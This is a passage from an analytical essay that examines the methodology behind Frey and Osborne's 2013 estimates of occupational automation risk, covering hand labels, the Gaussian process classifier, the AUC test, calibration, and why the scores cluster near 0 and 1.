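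Both situations occur in Perkio's results for real occupations, which used originality and "service orientation", an O*NET skill defined as actively looking for ways to help people. Loan officers score 30 for originality and 54 for service orientation, and are labelled 1. Flight attendants score 29 and 55, but are labelled 0. Because their scores are so close, the classifier gave both occupations 0.49. Mathematicians score 71 and 30, and got 0.48 because hardly any labelled occupations had similar scores. The classifier had given them 0.84 when it used service orientation alone and 0.33 when it used originality alone.

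Historians ended up at 0.50 with an originality of 0, which is presumably a gap in the data and not a verdict on historians.

The value of 0.5 is therefore a default that Frey and Osborne chose. Someone who had expected only one occupation in ten to be automatable could have set a negative mean instead of 0, and the probabilities for isolated occupations would have moved towards 0.1. With the variance of 9 from the invented case, the approximation above gives a mean of about −4.7. The mean has to be that far below 0 because averaging over so much uncertainty pulls the probability back towards 0.5. Zero is the usual choice and fits the nearly even split of the labels, but that split came from the labellers' own selection of occupations.

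### From the hand label to the truth

Everything so far concerns y, the hand label. Frey and Osborne wanted to know about something else, which they called z: whether an occupation is truly computerisable. They accepted that nobody can judge z until the occupation has been computerised, "at some indeterminate point in the future". They described y as a noisy version of z, and then gave z the same formula as y:

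P(z = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

The latent score f still comes entirely from the hand labels, so replacing y with z changes what the probability is supposed to mean but not its value. In the model, the probability that an occupation is truly computerisable equals the probability that it would be labelled 1.

A real correction for noise would need error rates. Suppose the labellers gave a 1 to every computerisable occupation but also, by mistake, to a fifth of the others. Then

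P(y = 1) = P(z = 1) + 0.2 × (1 − P(z = 1))

and an occupation with a 0.6 chance of the label 1 would have only a 0.5 chance of being computerisable. To estimate that fifth, somebody would have to know z for at least some occupations, and Frey and Osborne knew it for none. The output is at best the probability that the labellers would say yes. Even this is a stretch for the unlabelled occupations, because the group had labelled only those it felt sure about.

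Frey and Osborne hoped the classifier would correct mistaken labels, but it may also override a sound one when the measures leave out the labellers' reasons for it. In Perkio's two-measure version, hunters and trappers had the label 0 but got a probability of 0.81. Their closest match was technical writers, who need about as much originality and service orientation and had the label 1. Neither measure covers the fact that hunters work in forests. The nine measures used in 2013 describe jobs more fully, but the same problem can happen with any short list.

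If the scores estimate what the labellers would say, they should change when different people do the labelling. In *Towards better healthcare*, Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019) asked 150 healthcare practitioners how automatable their own work activities were with existing technology, using the four-point scale that Duckworth and colleagues had used with 156 technical experts. They trained a Gaussian process model on each group's answers and used both models to score 191 healthcare activities. The average score was 2.54 with the technical experts' answers and 2.26 with the practitioners'.

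| Activity | Technical experts | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Operating on patients | 3.05 | 2.10 |
| Diagnosing dental conditions | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Entering patient data into computers | 3.21 | 2.57 |
| Counselling clients on mental health | 1.38 | 1.75 |

The technical experts' model puts surgery at "could be mostly automated today", and the practitioners' model puts it at "mostly not automatable". Part of the gap may come from the survey design, since the practitioners rated whole activities and the technical experts rated tasks, but a one-point difference on a scale from 1 to 4 is large. The practitioners know what the work involves, while the technical experts know the machines, and there is no known true value to show which group is closer. On average, the practitioners said they would welcome the complete automation of many of their activities, so they weren't simply protecting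 their jobs.

### Nine measures out of hundreds

Frey and Osborne chose the nine measures because of their theory of bottlenecks, but they didn't require the classifier to give lower scores to jobs that need more dexterity or persuasion. The classifier learns the direction of each effect from the labels, so the results can show whether the measures behaved as bottlenecks.

Three of them did not. Coelli and Borland calculated how each measure changes, on average, between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1. They used O*NET's original scales, which run up to 7 for level. Perkio tested each measure on its own by training the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. The AUC in the table is the chance that the classifier ranks a random occupation labelled 1 above a random one labelled 0, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

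| Measure | AUC on its own (Perkio) | Change from score 0 to score 1 (Coelli and Borland) |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.88 | −1.60 |
| Social perceptiveness | 0.85 | −1.24 |
| Fine arts | 0.71 | −0.83 |
| Negotiation | 0.71 | −1.08 |
| Persuasion | 0.71 | −1.21 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 0.66 | −1.33 |
| Manual dexterity | 0.55 | +1.07 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.42 | +0.27 |
| Cramped work space | 0.42 | +0.42 |

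The six creative and social measures fall as the computerisation score rises, as expected if they are obstacles to automation. All three measures of perception and manipulation rise with the score, so an occupation that needs more manual dexterity tends to get a higher score, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Coelli and Borland think the likely reason is that the measures are correlated. Jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less originality, negotiation and persuasion, so the classifier gives them high scores. They also fitted a logistic regression to the same nine measures and 70 labels. The positive link with manual dexterity shrank from 1.07 to 0.41, and the link with cramped work space almost disappeared. They couldn't find out why the pattern is so much stronger in the 2013 scores, because Frey and Osborne had not published enough detail about the calculation.

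In the regression, occupations that required more negotiation were more likely to have the label 1 when the other eight measures were held constant. It's hard to think of a reason why negotiation would make a job easier to automate. Negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness rise and fall together, and 70 occupations are too few to separate their effects, so we can't tell from the scores which social skill protects a job.

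Coelli and Borland have a deeper objection, which is that they doubt the method is flexible enough to represent a bottleneck. If one unautomatable task is enough to keep a worker in the job, then a high value on any one of the nine measures should be enough for a low probability of automation, whatever the other eight are. A Gaussian process can in principle come close to such a rule, but for each bottleneck it would need labelled occupations that are high on that one and low on the others. It could not learn the rule for manual work, because the labellers had not treated manual skill as an obstacle to automation.

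Perkio also searched for better measures among 67 that O*NET had for all or nearly all of the occupations. Originality ranked first on both AUC and marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed labels. Its AUC alone was 0.88, about the same as the 0.87 for the nine measures together. Several measures that Frey and Osborne had left out also did well alone, including service orientation (0.85), inductive reasoning (0.84) and learning strategies (0.84).

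Perkio then added measures one at a time, keeping whichever gave the highest likelihood, and concluded that originality and service orientation were the best set. Adding a third measure lowered the likelihood, which must mean that the search missed the best settings. A very long lengthscale removes a measure's influence on the model, so adding a measure can't lower the best achievable likelihood. Perkio attributed the drop to redundant information and too few labels, which can't explain it for the same reason.

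The log likelihoods also look wrong. A model that gave every occupation a probability of 0.5 would get about −49 on 70 labels, yet the best figure in the project is −1,722. The choice of service orientation as the second measure is therefore doubtful. The result for originality is more secure, since the AUC doesn't depend on the likelihood calculation.

Even so, the comparison shows how much individual scores depend on the choice of measures. When Perkio went from originality alone to originality plus service orientation, scores changed by 0.11 on average. Telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne list among the high-risk sales occupations, got 0.59 from the two measures, below the 0.7 cut-off. Some of the difference from Frey and Osborne's score comes from Laplace's more cautious method. Two sets of measures can reproduce the labels about equally well and still put an unlabelled occupation on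 different sides of the cut-off.

Later researchers mostly stopped choosing a handful of measures. Duckworth and colleagues used all 120 of O*NET's measures of skills, knowledge and abilities to predict experts' ratings of tasks. This left less room for the analyst's preferences to affect the result, but prediction was still hard. Two of the other methods they tried, a random forest and an ordinal regression, did worse than always guessing the average rating. The measures also still described whole occupations, so every task in an occupation started with the same 120 numbers, whether it was filing or negotiating.

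Stephany and Lorenz replaced O*NET with PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which workers report how often they do 39 kinds of task. Workers in the occupations that their Austrian experts expected to change used a calculator or spreadsheet much more often than other workers, and did long spells of physical work less often. In the 2013 scores, by contrast, manual work goes with a higher risk. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Austrian experts were asked a different question, about significant change within ten years. But the choice of measures can't be the only reason the results differ, because the difference was already present in the experts' labels. *From Occupations to Tasks (2025)* used a language model called BERT to predict automatability task by task rather than by occupation.

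## Testing the classifier

Before scoring all 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne tested whether a classifier could predict hand labels withheld from it. They split the 70 labelled occupations into two random halves, trained the classifier on one half and used it to predict the labels of the other. They did this for 100 splits and averaged the results. They compared three models: the Gaussian process with the squared-exponential covariance, a close variant with a rational quadratic covariance, and a linear model equivalent to logistic regression.

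| Model | AUC | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (chosen) | 0.894 | −163.3 |
| Rational quadratic | 0.893 | −163.7 |
| Linear | 0.827 | −205.0 |

One minus the AUC is the share of pairs, such as cashiers (labelled 1) and registered nurses (labelled 0), that a model puts in the wrong order. A typical test half has about 18 occupations labelled 1 and 17 labelled 0, which makes 306 pairs. The chosen model put about 32 of them in the wrong order and the linear model about 53. The two Gaussian process models with curved functions differed by less than one pair, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

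The gap between the curved models and the linear one is larger, but 70 occupations are a small sample. By the usual formula, an AUC near 0.9 from 37 ones and 33 zeros has a standard error of about 0.04. Repeating the split a hundred times averages out the chance differences between splits but adds no new occupations. All the models were tested on the same task, so the gap is probably more reliable than either figure alone, though the paper doesn't report how much it varied between splits. The final version learned from all 70 labels instead of 35, so it probably predicts labels somewhat better than the test suggests.

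The test takes Frey and Osborne's labels as correct and measures how well an algorithm can reproduce them, although they introduced it as a way of examining "the accuracy of our subjective assessments". They described the result more carefully, saying that the labels were "systematically and consistently related" to the nine O*NET variables. This is true, but labels can be consistent and wrong. If someone gave a 1 to every occupation with below-average originality, without thinking about machines at all, a classifier that used originality could predict those labels almost perfectly. The real labels came from reading task lists, but they also follow originality closely, since that measure alone gave an AUC of 0.88 in Perkio's project.

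The test also covered only easy cases, because the labellers had picked the occupations they were surest about. Telling cashiers from nurses is much easier than deciding about dental assistants or librarians. The AUC for the 632 unlabelled occupations is unknown and probably lower. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it also can't show whether an occupation should have a probability of 0.98 or 0.6.

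In 2018 Osborne and Frey used the AUC to defend their estimate against a much lower OECD estimate based on a linear model. Both studies took their information about automatability from the same 70 labels. Osborne and Frey argued that the only reasonable way to choose between the models was therefore to see which better predicted labels held back from it, and theirs did. This is a fair argument about which model better reproduces the labellers' judgments, but if those judgments were biased, that model will also reproduce more of the bias.

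### The unexplained log-likelihoods

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct labels. Unlike the AUC, it falls sharply when the model makes confident mistakes, so it should be useful for judging scores close to 0 or 1. Giving every occupation a probability of 0.5 would produce a log-likelihood of about −24 on 35 labels, using natural logarithms. Frey and Osborne reported −163.3 for their best model and didn't explain the scale.

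If −163.3 is the average per split, the classifier did far worse than guessing, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels would be under 1%. A model with a good AUC can do this badly if a few of its mistakes are extremely confident. If −163.3 is instead the total for all 100 splits, the geometric mean would be about 95%, which is implausibly high. For the published scores it is only 78% on the 70 labels, even though the classifier was trained on them. A total over ten splits would look normal, at about −16 per split, but the paper describes 100 splits.

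Coelli and Borland, who worked from the journal version, mention that the chosen model had the best log-likelihood but don't discuss the size of the numbers. The ranking of the three models holds on any scale, as long as all three use the same one. Until somebody explains the scale, the numbers can't be used as evidence for or against the classifier's confidence.

### Labels that the classifier overrode

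The appendix to the 2013 paper prints the hand labels beside the final scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two agree for 64 of the 70 occupations. These are the exceptions:

| Occupation | Hand label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Transportation, storage and distribution managers | 0 | 0.59 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 |
| Hunters and trappers | 0 | 0.77 |
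| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |

In the 1,221 pairs of an occupation labelled 1 and an occupation labelled 0, the published scores put only 45 in the wrong order, an AUC of 0.96. Waiters are in 23 of those 45 pairs. This comparison isn't a second test of the classifier, because it had learned from all 70 labels before producing the scores.

With 0.7 as the cut-off for high risk, the classifier's results match the labels for 30 of the 37 occupations labelled 1 (automatable) and 31 of the 33 labelled 0 (not automatable). Bus drivers (0.67) and delivery drivers (0.69) fall just below the cut-off, so the 47% figure excludes them even though the labellers considered all their tasks automatable. The figure includes waiters, whose job the labellers considered non-automatable.

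*Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article from the US think tank American Action Forum, treats the mismatches as a reason for doubt, because Frey and Osborne were supposed to be surest about these occupations. Frey and Osborne had expected some mismatches because they wanted the classifier to correct mistaken labels.

Some of the six look more like errors by the classifier than corrections to the labels. Frey and Osborne's own theory supports labelling maids 0, because most homes are cluttered, and none of the nine measures records clutter directly. Hunters and trappers, whose score was also too high with Perkio's two measures, still got 0.77 with all nine. Law clerks, labelled 1, have almost the same score as judges, labelled 0 (0.41 and 0.40). The classifier seems to have been unable to tell the two apart, which doesn't show that the labellers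 were wrong about clerks.

The classifier lowered the scores of surveyors and law clerks, who do professional work, and raised those of maids, trappers and waiters. We would expect this if it had learned that jobs needing less originality and social skill are automatable, and then applied that pattern to the jobs whose labels didn't fit it, whether or not those labels were mistakes.

Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Frey and Osborne called their predictions "strikingly in line" with technological trends in knowledge work, giving the example that paralegals were at high risk and lawyers at low risk. But the labellers had given paralegals a 1 and lawyers a 0, so the classifier was mostly repeating those labels. Frey and Osborne also praised it for identifying cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers as the high-risk jobs in sales. The labellers had already given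 cashiers a 1, but the other two were real predictions.

### Waiters and Eatsa

Waiters are the most extreme mismatch and the only one Osborne and Frey discussed in 2018. In April of that year, they cited the chain Eatsa as vindication, but it had already closed most of its restaurants.

The first Eatsa opened in San Francisco in 2015. Customers ordered quinoa bowls at a kiosk or on their phones and collected them from a glass-fronted cubbyhole. The restaurant had no cashiers, but workers in the back prepared the bowls, as Maze reported in *Eatsa closes all but 2 locations* (2017). According to Business Insider's *Some of San Francisco's robot-run restaurants are failing* (2020), employees hidden behind the cubbyholes put the food in while the window flashed black. Restaurant Business' *High-tech Eatsa closes majority of its units* says a "concierge" was there to answer questions.

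In October 2017 Eatsa closed five of its seven restaurants. The last one closed in February 2019, at first "temporarily". That July the landlord posted a notice demanding more than $24,000 in unpaid rent (SFist, 2019). The same month, the company became Brightloom, a restaurant technology supplier that planned to combine its own products with software licensed from Starbucks (Axios, *Eatsa partners with Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom*, 2019).

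These closures don't prove the classifier wrong. The company said it had expanded too quickly, and its spokeswoman told Restaurant Business that the main challenge was "getting the food product right". Restaurants with waiters fail for the same reasons. The ordering system seems to have worked, since Maze reports that the first branch averaged 300 to 400 customers an hour at peak times. Restaurant Hospitality lists four other restaurant brands that were using Eatsa's technology in 2019.

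Neither Eatsa's opening nor its failure shows whether machines could do all of a waiter's tasks, because Eatsa gave many of those tasks to customers and kitchen staff. The labellers were allowed to assume that a task could be simplified, so one could argue that this counts as automation. But then the right label depends on how much of a restaurant's service its owner may drop, and the nine measures have no bearing on that. Even if Eatsa had been a clear success, it would have confirmed only one override out of six, chosen after the event.

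### Similar work with very different scores

Brandes and Wattenhofer also used their task probabilities, which average out to each occupation's published score, to look for errors without collecting new labels. They left out one occupation at a time and repeated the calculation. They gave each task of the missing occupation the average probability of similar tasks elsewhere and calculated a new score from these, weighting each task by its estimated share of the job. For more than half of the occupations, the result was within 20 percentage points of the published score. These are some of the cases they discuss:

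| Occupation | Published score | Score from similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation and benefits managers | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Judges | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chemists | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| First-line supervisors of production workers | 0.016 | 0.83 |

The original calculation had to give 21 of the 23 tasks of compensation and benefits managers a probability of 1 to reach 0.96 for the occupation. One of the 21 is negotiating bargaining agreements, although negotiation is among Frey and Osborne's own bottleneck variables. Brandes and Wattenhofer compared the tasks with similar ones by hand and preferred their own figure of 0.09. They thought the right probability for the supervisors was between the two scores, because keeping attendance records is easy to automate but analysing production schedules is not.

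Their method treats an occupation's score as an average over its tasks, which is a problem because Frey and Osborne meant the probability that machines could do all of the tasks. A supervisor's job could consist mostly of automatable tasks and still deserve a score near 0 if machines can't do the rest. The supervisors are therefore a weak objection to the 2013 scores. Compensation managers are a much stronger one, because their score of 0.96 requires every task to be automatable, and similar tasks in other occupations suggest that few are.

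The task probabilities also come from the published scores, so the method can show that two scores conflict but not which is wrong. Brandes and Wattenhofer therefore go too far when they conclude from the small change for judges that the published score is correct, because the scores for all legal work could be too high and still agree with one another.

They also noticed that computer programmers and developers of software applications share many similar tasks but have very different scores. The 2013 appendix contains several other pairs like this:

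| Higher-scoring occupation | Score | Lower-scoring occupation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and benefits managers | 0.96 | Human resources managers | 0.0055 |
| Tour guides and escorts | 0.91 | Travel guides | 0.057 |
| Metal and plastic patternmakers | 0.90 | Fabric and apparel patternmakers | 0.0049 |
| Barbers | 0.80 | Hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists | 0.11 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
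| Middle school teachers | 0.17 | Elementary school teachers | 0.0044 |

Some of these differences may be reasonable. For example, hairdressers, who were labelled 0, probably need more originality than barbers. But it's hard to think of a machine that could replace nearly all tour guides and hardly any travel guides. Since the score depends only on the nine measures, either the two occupations' measures are far apart or the classifier's function is very steep between them. Compensation and benefits specialists got 0.47, about half their managers' score, which is odd for a theory that treats social skill as protection against automation.

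The AUC test couldn't have revealed any of this. Of the twelve occupations in the table, only hairdressers had a hand label.

### Would other training occupations have changed the result?

Frey and Osborne claimed that their findings were "robust to the choice of the 70 occupations" used for training. Their evidence was the same 100 splits. They reasoned that if a classifier trained on almost any half of the labels can predict the other half, slight changes to the training set are unlikely to change the scores of the 702 occupations much.

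The splits make it unlikely that the AUC depends on one or two unusual occupations. But every half came from the same 70 clear cases, labelled by the same group of people. Frey and Osborne didn't try a different selection of occupations, such as a random one, or a second group of labellers. Frühwirt and Duckworth's later results for healthcare suggest that other labellers could have changed some scores a good deal.

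A classifier that predicts 35 labels well may also give unstable scores across all 702 occupations. Two classifiers could both rank cashiers above nurses but give different scores to carpenters, whose published score is 0.72. The appendix lists 58 occupations with scores from 0.65 to 0.75, including janitors, personal care aides and bus drivers, and a small change in the training data could move any of them across the 0.7 threshold.

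Frey and Osborne could have used each of the 100 classifiers they had already trained to score all 702 occupations, then reported how much the share of employment in occupations scoring above 0.7 varied. Because each classifier was trained on only 35 labels, this would probably have exaggerated the variation, but it would have given readers a range to compare with the single figure of 47%.

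## Why the scores gather near 0 and 1

The appendix to the 2013 paper lists all 702 scores. Counted by tenths of the scale, with a score on a boundary going into the higher row, they look like this:

| Computerisation score | Occupations | Share of the 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 168 | 24% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 37 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 32 | 5% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 33 | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 28 | 4% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 32 | 5% |
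| 0.6 to 0.7 | 52 | 7% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 56 | 8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 93 | 13% |
| 0.9 and above | 171 | 24% |

Nearly half of the occupations (339) score below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the distribution is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks. The low peak is narrow. Of the 168 occupations below 0.1, 139 are below 0.05 and 49 are below 0.01. The high peak rises gradually from about 0.6, and no score is above 0.99.

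The classifier gave extreme scores almost as often to the 632 occupations that the labellers had passed over as to the 70 they had labelled by hand. Of the 632, 48% have scores in the outer tenths of the range, compared with 53% of the 70, even though the labellers had picked those 70 because they were surest about them.

### What the logistic curve does

Coelli and Borland think the two peaks are probably "a simple artefact" of combining the logistic curve, which turns latent scores into probabilities, with a nearly even split between the labels 1 and 0. The curve does contribute, because it squeezes a wide range of latent scores into a narrow band of probabilities at either end. Latent scores from about −5.9 (recreational therapists, with a probability of 0.0028) to −2.2 all fall in the lowest tenth of the probability scale, while only those from 0 to 0.4 fall between 0.5 and 0.6.

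Running the curve backwards shows what the scores looked like before the squeeze. The published scores are rounded, so these counts are to the nearest ten:

| Latent score | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | 80 |
| −4 to −2 | 100 |
| −2 to 0 | 120 |
| 0 to 2 | 220 |
| 2 to 4 | 170 |
| Above 4 | 20 |

On this scale, the occupations have one main peak, a little above zero, and a long tail on the low side. With narrower intervals, a slight second bulge appears around −3.5, but there is no gap in the middle, so the occupations do not form two separate groups.

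The curve doesn't produce two peaks by itself, however. Suppose that latent scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. If their standard deviation is below about 1.4 (the square root of 2), the probabilities have a single peak at 0.5. Above that, they have two peaks, which move outwards as the spread grows:

| Standard deviation of the latent scores | Share of probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
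|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 66% |

The latent scores recovered from the appendix have a standard deviation of about 2.7. A bell curve with that spread would give 42% of occupations a probability under 0.1 or over 0.9, close to the actual 48%. So most of the clustering comes from the wide spread of the latent scores, which still needs explaining. An even split of labels helps explain why the two peaks are about the same size, but not why the scores are so spread out.

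Coelli and Borland's calculations show how much the spread of the scores depends on the model. They kept the 70 labels and the nine O*NET measures but replaced the Gaussian process with a standard logistic regression, and then with an extended one that included squares and interactions of the measures. The share of employment in occupations scoring above 0.95 was 16.7% in Frey and Osborne's results, 30.5% with the standard regression and 46.5% with the extended one.

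The Gaussian process was therefore the least extreme of the three at the top of the scale. One likely reason is that it averages over many possible latent scores, while an ordinary logistic regression uses only the best-fitting weights. With 70 labels and nine or more measures, those weights can become very large. In the standard regression, raising social perceptiveness by one standard deviation lowers the latent score by about 6 if the other measures stay the same, which is enough to take an occupation from 0.95 to 0.05. If a regression can separate the 1s from the 0s perfectly, the weights can grow without limit, because doubling them all always makes the correct labels more probable.

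A more conservative model can also produce scores that are not close to 0 or 1. Scores from Perkio's two-measure version ran from 0.13 to 0.86, so none were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

### Yes-or-no labels and clear cases

Labels that are only 0 or 1 don't by themselves force the scores towards 0 and 1. A classifier trained on them gives middling probabilities when similar occupations have different labels. Weather forecasters likewise learn from records of days when it either rained or didn't, and they can still forecast a 30% chance of rain because similar mornings have led to different afternoons.

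The 2013 training set included few similar occupations with opposite labels, because the labellers skipped the occupations they were unsure about. If every occupation in the set that needs little originality is labelled 1 and every one that needs a lot is labelled 0, a steep function fits best. Labels for the skipped occupations in between would probably have been mixed, and fitting them would have required a flatter function.

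Stephany and Lorenz, joined by Jan Kluge for the 2023 final version of their Austrian study, tested both effects. They turned their 35 experts' yes/no answers into training data in two ways. In the first, they used only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, labelling 29 of them 0 (childcare workers, for example) and 16 of them 1 (bookkeeping clerks, for example). In the second, called the fractional model, they labelled every occupation with the share of experts who had said yes. Lawyers got 0.30 and accountants 0.63, whereas the first method left both out.

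Stephany and Lorenz then matched the occupations to individual workers in the PIAAC skills survey. Their models used each worker's reported tasks, age, education, test results, firm size and other characteristics. They fitted the models to German workers because only the German data had sufficiently detailed occupation codes. They used 868 workers for the yes/no model and 1,658 for the fractional model, then predicted scores for 2,051 workers in Austria.

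| What the model learned from | Austrian workers scoring above 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Yes/no labels, at least 90% of experts agreeing | 57% |
| Yes/no labels, at least 75% agreeing | 45% |
| Yes/no labels, 50% threshold | 24% |
| Share of experts saying yes | 12% |

The yes/no models produced two peaks and the fractional model a single hump. Both kinds used the logistic curve, so the curve alone can't explain the two peaks. The broad occupational groups ranked in nearly the same order under both, with clerical workers well ahead. Linear discriminant analysis, another yes/no model, gave similar results, with shares of 54%, 48% and 25% at the three levels of agreement.

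The first three rows all use yes/no labels and the same type of model, so comparing them shows the effect of using only clear cases. Adding the occupations on which experts were divided cut the high-risk share from 45% to 24%. Replacing the yes/no labels with the experts' actual shares cut it further, to 12%. The 57% figure is the least reliable, because the published answers show only 12 occupations on which 90% of the experts agreed, and eight of those are zeros.

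The 45% and the 12% do not strictly contradict each other. If 63% of experts say yes about accountants, a perfect model of the majority opinion would give accountants a score of 1, which is above 0.7, while a perfect model of the share of experts saying yes would give them 0.63, which is below it. At least 70% of the experts said yes for only 18 of the roughly 100 occupations, so a low figure from the fractional model is unsurprising.

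Stephany and Lorenz consider the lower figures more plausible, partly because the fractional model predicted unseen data better. The correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.68, compared with slightly over 0.6 for the yes/no models. This is weak support, since the two kinds of model were predicting different outcomes. In their 2021 version, which used a smaller sample, Stephany and Lorenz found that the yes/no model fitted significantly better and that lowering the agreement threshold towards 50% made no significant difference. In the final version, lowering the threshold nearly halves the result.

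The study shows that yes/no labels and clear cases can have a large effect, but not how much each contributed in 2013. The Austrian experts answered an easier question, about significant change rather than full automation, and the models were not Gaussian processes. The similarity between 45% and the American 47% is therefore largely a coincidence. The final version also lists a 75% agreement threshold for the 2013 study, but Frey and Osborne report none.

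### Measures that rise and fall together

The remaining candidates concern the O*NET measures. Frey and Osborne published the average of each measure for occupations with low (below 0.3), medium and high (above 0.7) scores. These are some of them, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
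| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

Occupations that need originality also tend to need persuasion, negotiation and an understanding of other people. Because the measures of these skills rise and fall together, their effects add up and push latent scores away from the middle. If the measures were unrelated, a high value on one would often offset a low value on another, and most occupations would have a latent score near the middle.

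To illustrate the possible size of this effect, suppose the latent score is the sum of six equally important measures. If the measures are uncorrelated and the sum has a standard deviation of 1, about 3% of the probabilities fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. If the measures are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation rises to about 2.4 and the share to 37%. Real measures are somewhere in between, and a model fitted to labels would adjust its weights, so this shows only that the effect could be large. The explanation is inferred from the method, and testing it would require refitting the classifier with less correlated measures and comparing the spread of the scores.

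The averages also don't support the idea of two natural kinds of occupation. The low-scoring group is distinct, with average originality about three standard deviations above that of the high-scoring group, but the medium and high groups have similar averages on nearly every measure.

The last possible explanation is that every worker in an occupation gets the same profile. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, criticised the 2013 approach for assuming that technology automates whole occupations rather than single tasks. A shared profile could make the distribution more extreme by hiding workers whose jobs are unusual. Stephany and Lorenz tested this by giving all workers in an occupation its median tasks. This raised the high-risk share in the fractional model from 12% to 20%, a smaller change than switching between yes/no and fractional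 outcomes produced. They don't report the same test for the yes/no model, which is closer to the 2013 method.

Osborne and Frey argued in 2018 that differences within occupations probably play a minor role, because a cashier's or taxi driver's job is essentially the same everywhere. The Austrian result fits a modest role better than a negligible one. Whether such differences can explain the much lower estimates of 9% and 14% from studies of individual jobs is a separate question.

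### Two waves of automation

Frey and Osborne (2013) suggested that the scores could serve as a rough timeline, and they interpreted the two peaks as a forecast of two waves of computerisation separated by a "technological plateau". The first wave would cover most transport, logistics, office support and production workers, and many jobs in services, sales and construction. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, which Frey and Osborne thought was the main obstacle to automating medium-scoring jobs such as installation, maintenance and repair. The second wave would reach managers, teachers, scientists and artists, and would require machines with creative and social intelligence.

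Coelli and Borland reject this interpretation because they regard the shape of the distribution as an artefact. Even if the shape were real, the scores would not show when jobs will be automated. The labellers judged what the equipment of 2013 could do, not when better equipment would arrive. A score near 0.5 reflects conflicting labels or a lack of similar labelled occupations. Court reporters scored 0.50 and crossing guards 0.49, but the method does not imply that these jobs will be automated later than telemarketing and earlier than nursing.

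The plateau also depends on the choice of scale. Frey and Osborne's medium category, from 0.3 to 0.7, covers 40% of the probability scale but contains only 21% of the occupations, so it looks sparse. On the latent scale, the same category covers about 16% of the range, so it is more crowded than average. If the timing of automation followed the latent score instead of the probability, there would be one long wave, busiest near the middle. The method gives no reason to prefer either version.

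Frey and Osborne's own averages only partly support their account of what holds back the medium category. Occupations in that category do score highest for cramped work space, as they say, but those in the high-probability category score slightly higher for finger and manual dexterity. If dexterity caused the plateau, it should have delayed the first wave of automation as well.

The prediction that creative and social work would be automated last follows from the theory of bottlenecks, so Frey and Osborne could have made it even if all the scores had been between 0.4 and 0.6.

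### Ranking, confidence and calibration

Five years later, Osborne and Frey gave a different explanation, attributing the two peaks to "the confidence of our model", which confidently predicted that most occupations were either automatable or not. They considered this confidence credible because the model had predicted most of the held-out labels correctly, and they cited its AUC.

Whether most of the scores count as confident depends on the cutoff. About 67% of the occupations score below 0.2 or at least 0.8, but only 48% score below 0.1 or at least 0.9.

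The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether scores so close to 0 or 1 are justified. Moving every score eight ninths of the way towards 0.5 would change 0.95 to 0.55 and 0.05 to 0.45, and all 702 scores would lie between 0.44 and 0.56. The order would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But no occupation would score above 0.7, so the share of employment at high risk would fall from 47% to zero.

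The scores justify confidence only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the occupations scored 0.9 turn out to be automatable. Scores can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. For example, a doctor who always estimates a higher risk of death for sicker patients ranks them perfectly, but her estimates are badly calibrated if she tells them all that their risk is over 90% and half of them recover.

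Osborne and Frey's argument still has some merit, because if a classifier ranks clear cases well, some confidence about similar cases is justified. As a rough calculation, if the latent scores of the occupations labelled 1 and 0 follow two bell curves of equal width, a calibrated classifier with an AUC of 0.894 would get about 81% of the labels right and give about 38% of occupations scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. With an AUC of 0.92, that share would be 47%. The published share of 48% would therefore be reasonable if the final classifier could predict labels for all 702 occupations slightly better than the test versions predicted them for the clear cases. The final classifier learned from twice as many labels as the test versions, but the 632 unlabelled occupations are presumably harder to predict, so the published scores are probably too extreme even as predictions of what the labellers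 would have said.

Frey and Osborne's 100 random splits produced 3,500 predictions for held-out labels. They could have used these to check whether about nine tenths of the predictions near 0.9 belonged to occupations labelled 1, but they don't report doing so.

The appendix allows the scores to be compared only with labels the classifier had already learned from, which makes its calibration look better than it is. Nineteen labelled occupations score 0.9 or more. Their average score, 0.96, closely matches the share of them with the label 1, which is 18 of 19 (95%).

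Even a successful check on held-out labels would have shown only that the scores match the labellers' opinions. If the scores were calibrated to actual automatability, about 162 of the 171 occupations scoring 0.9 or more would be automatable. Nobody can test this, because the true outcomes aren't known.

### What a score of 0.95 means

Postal service clerks have a score of 0.95. This does not mean that machines could do 95% of a clerk's work or that 95% of clerks will lose their jobs.

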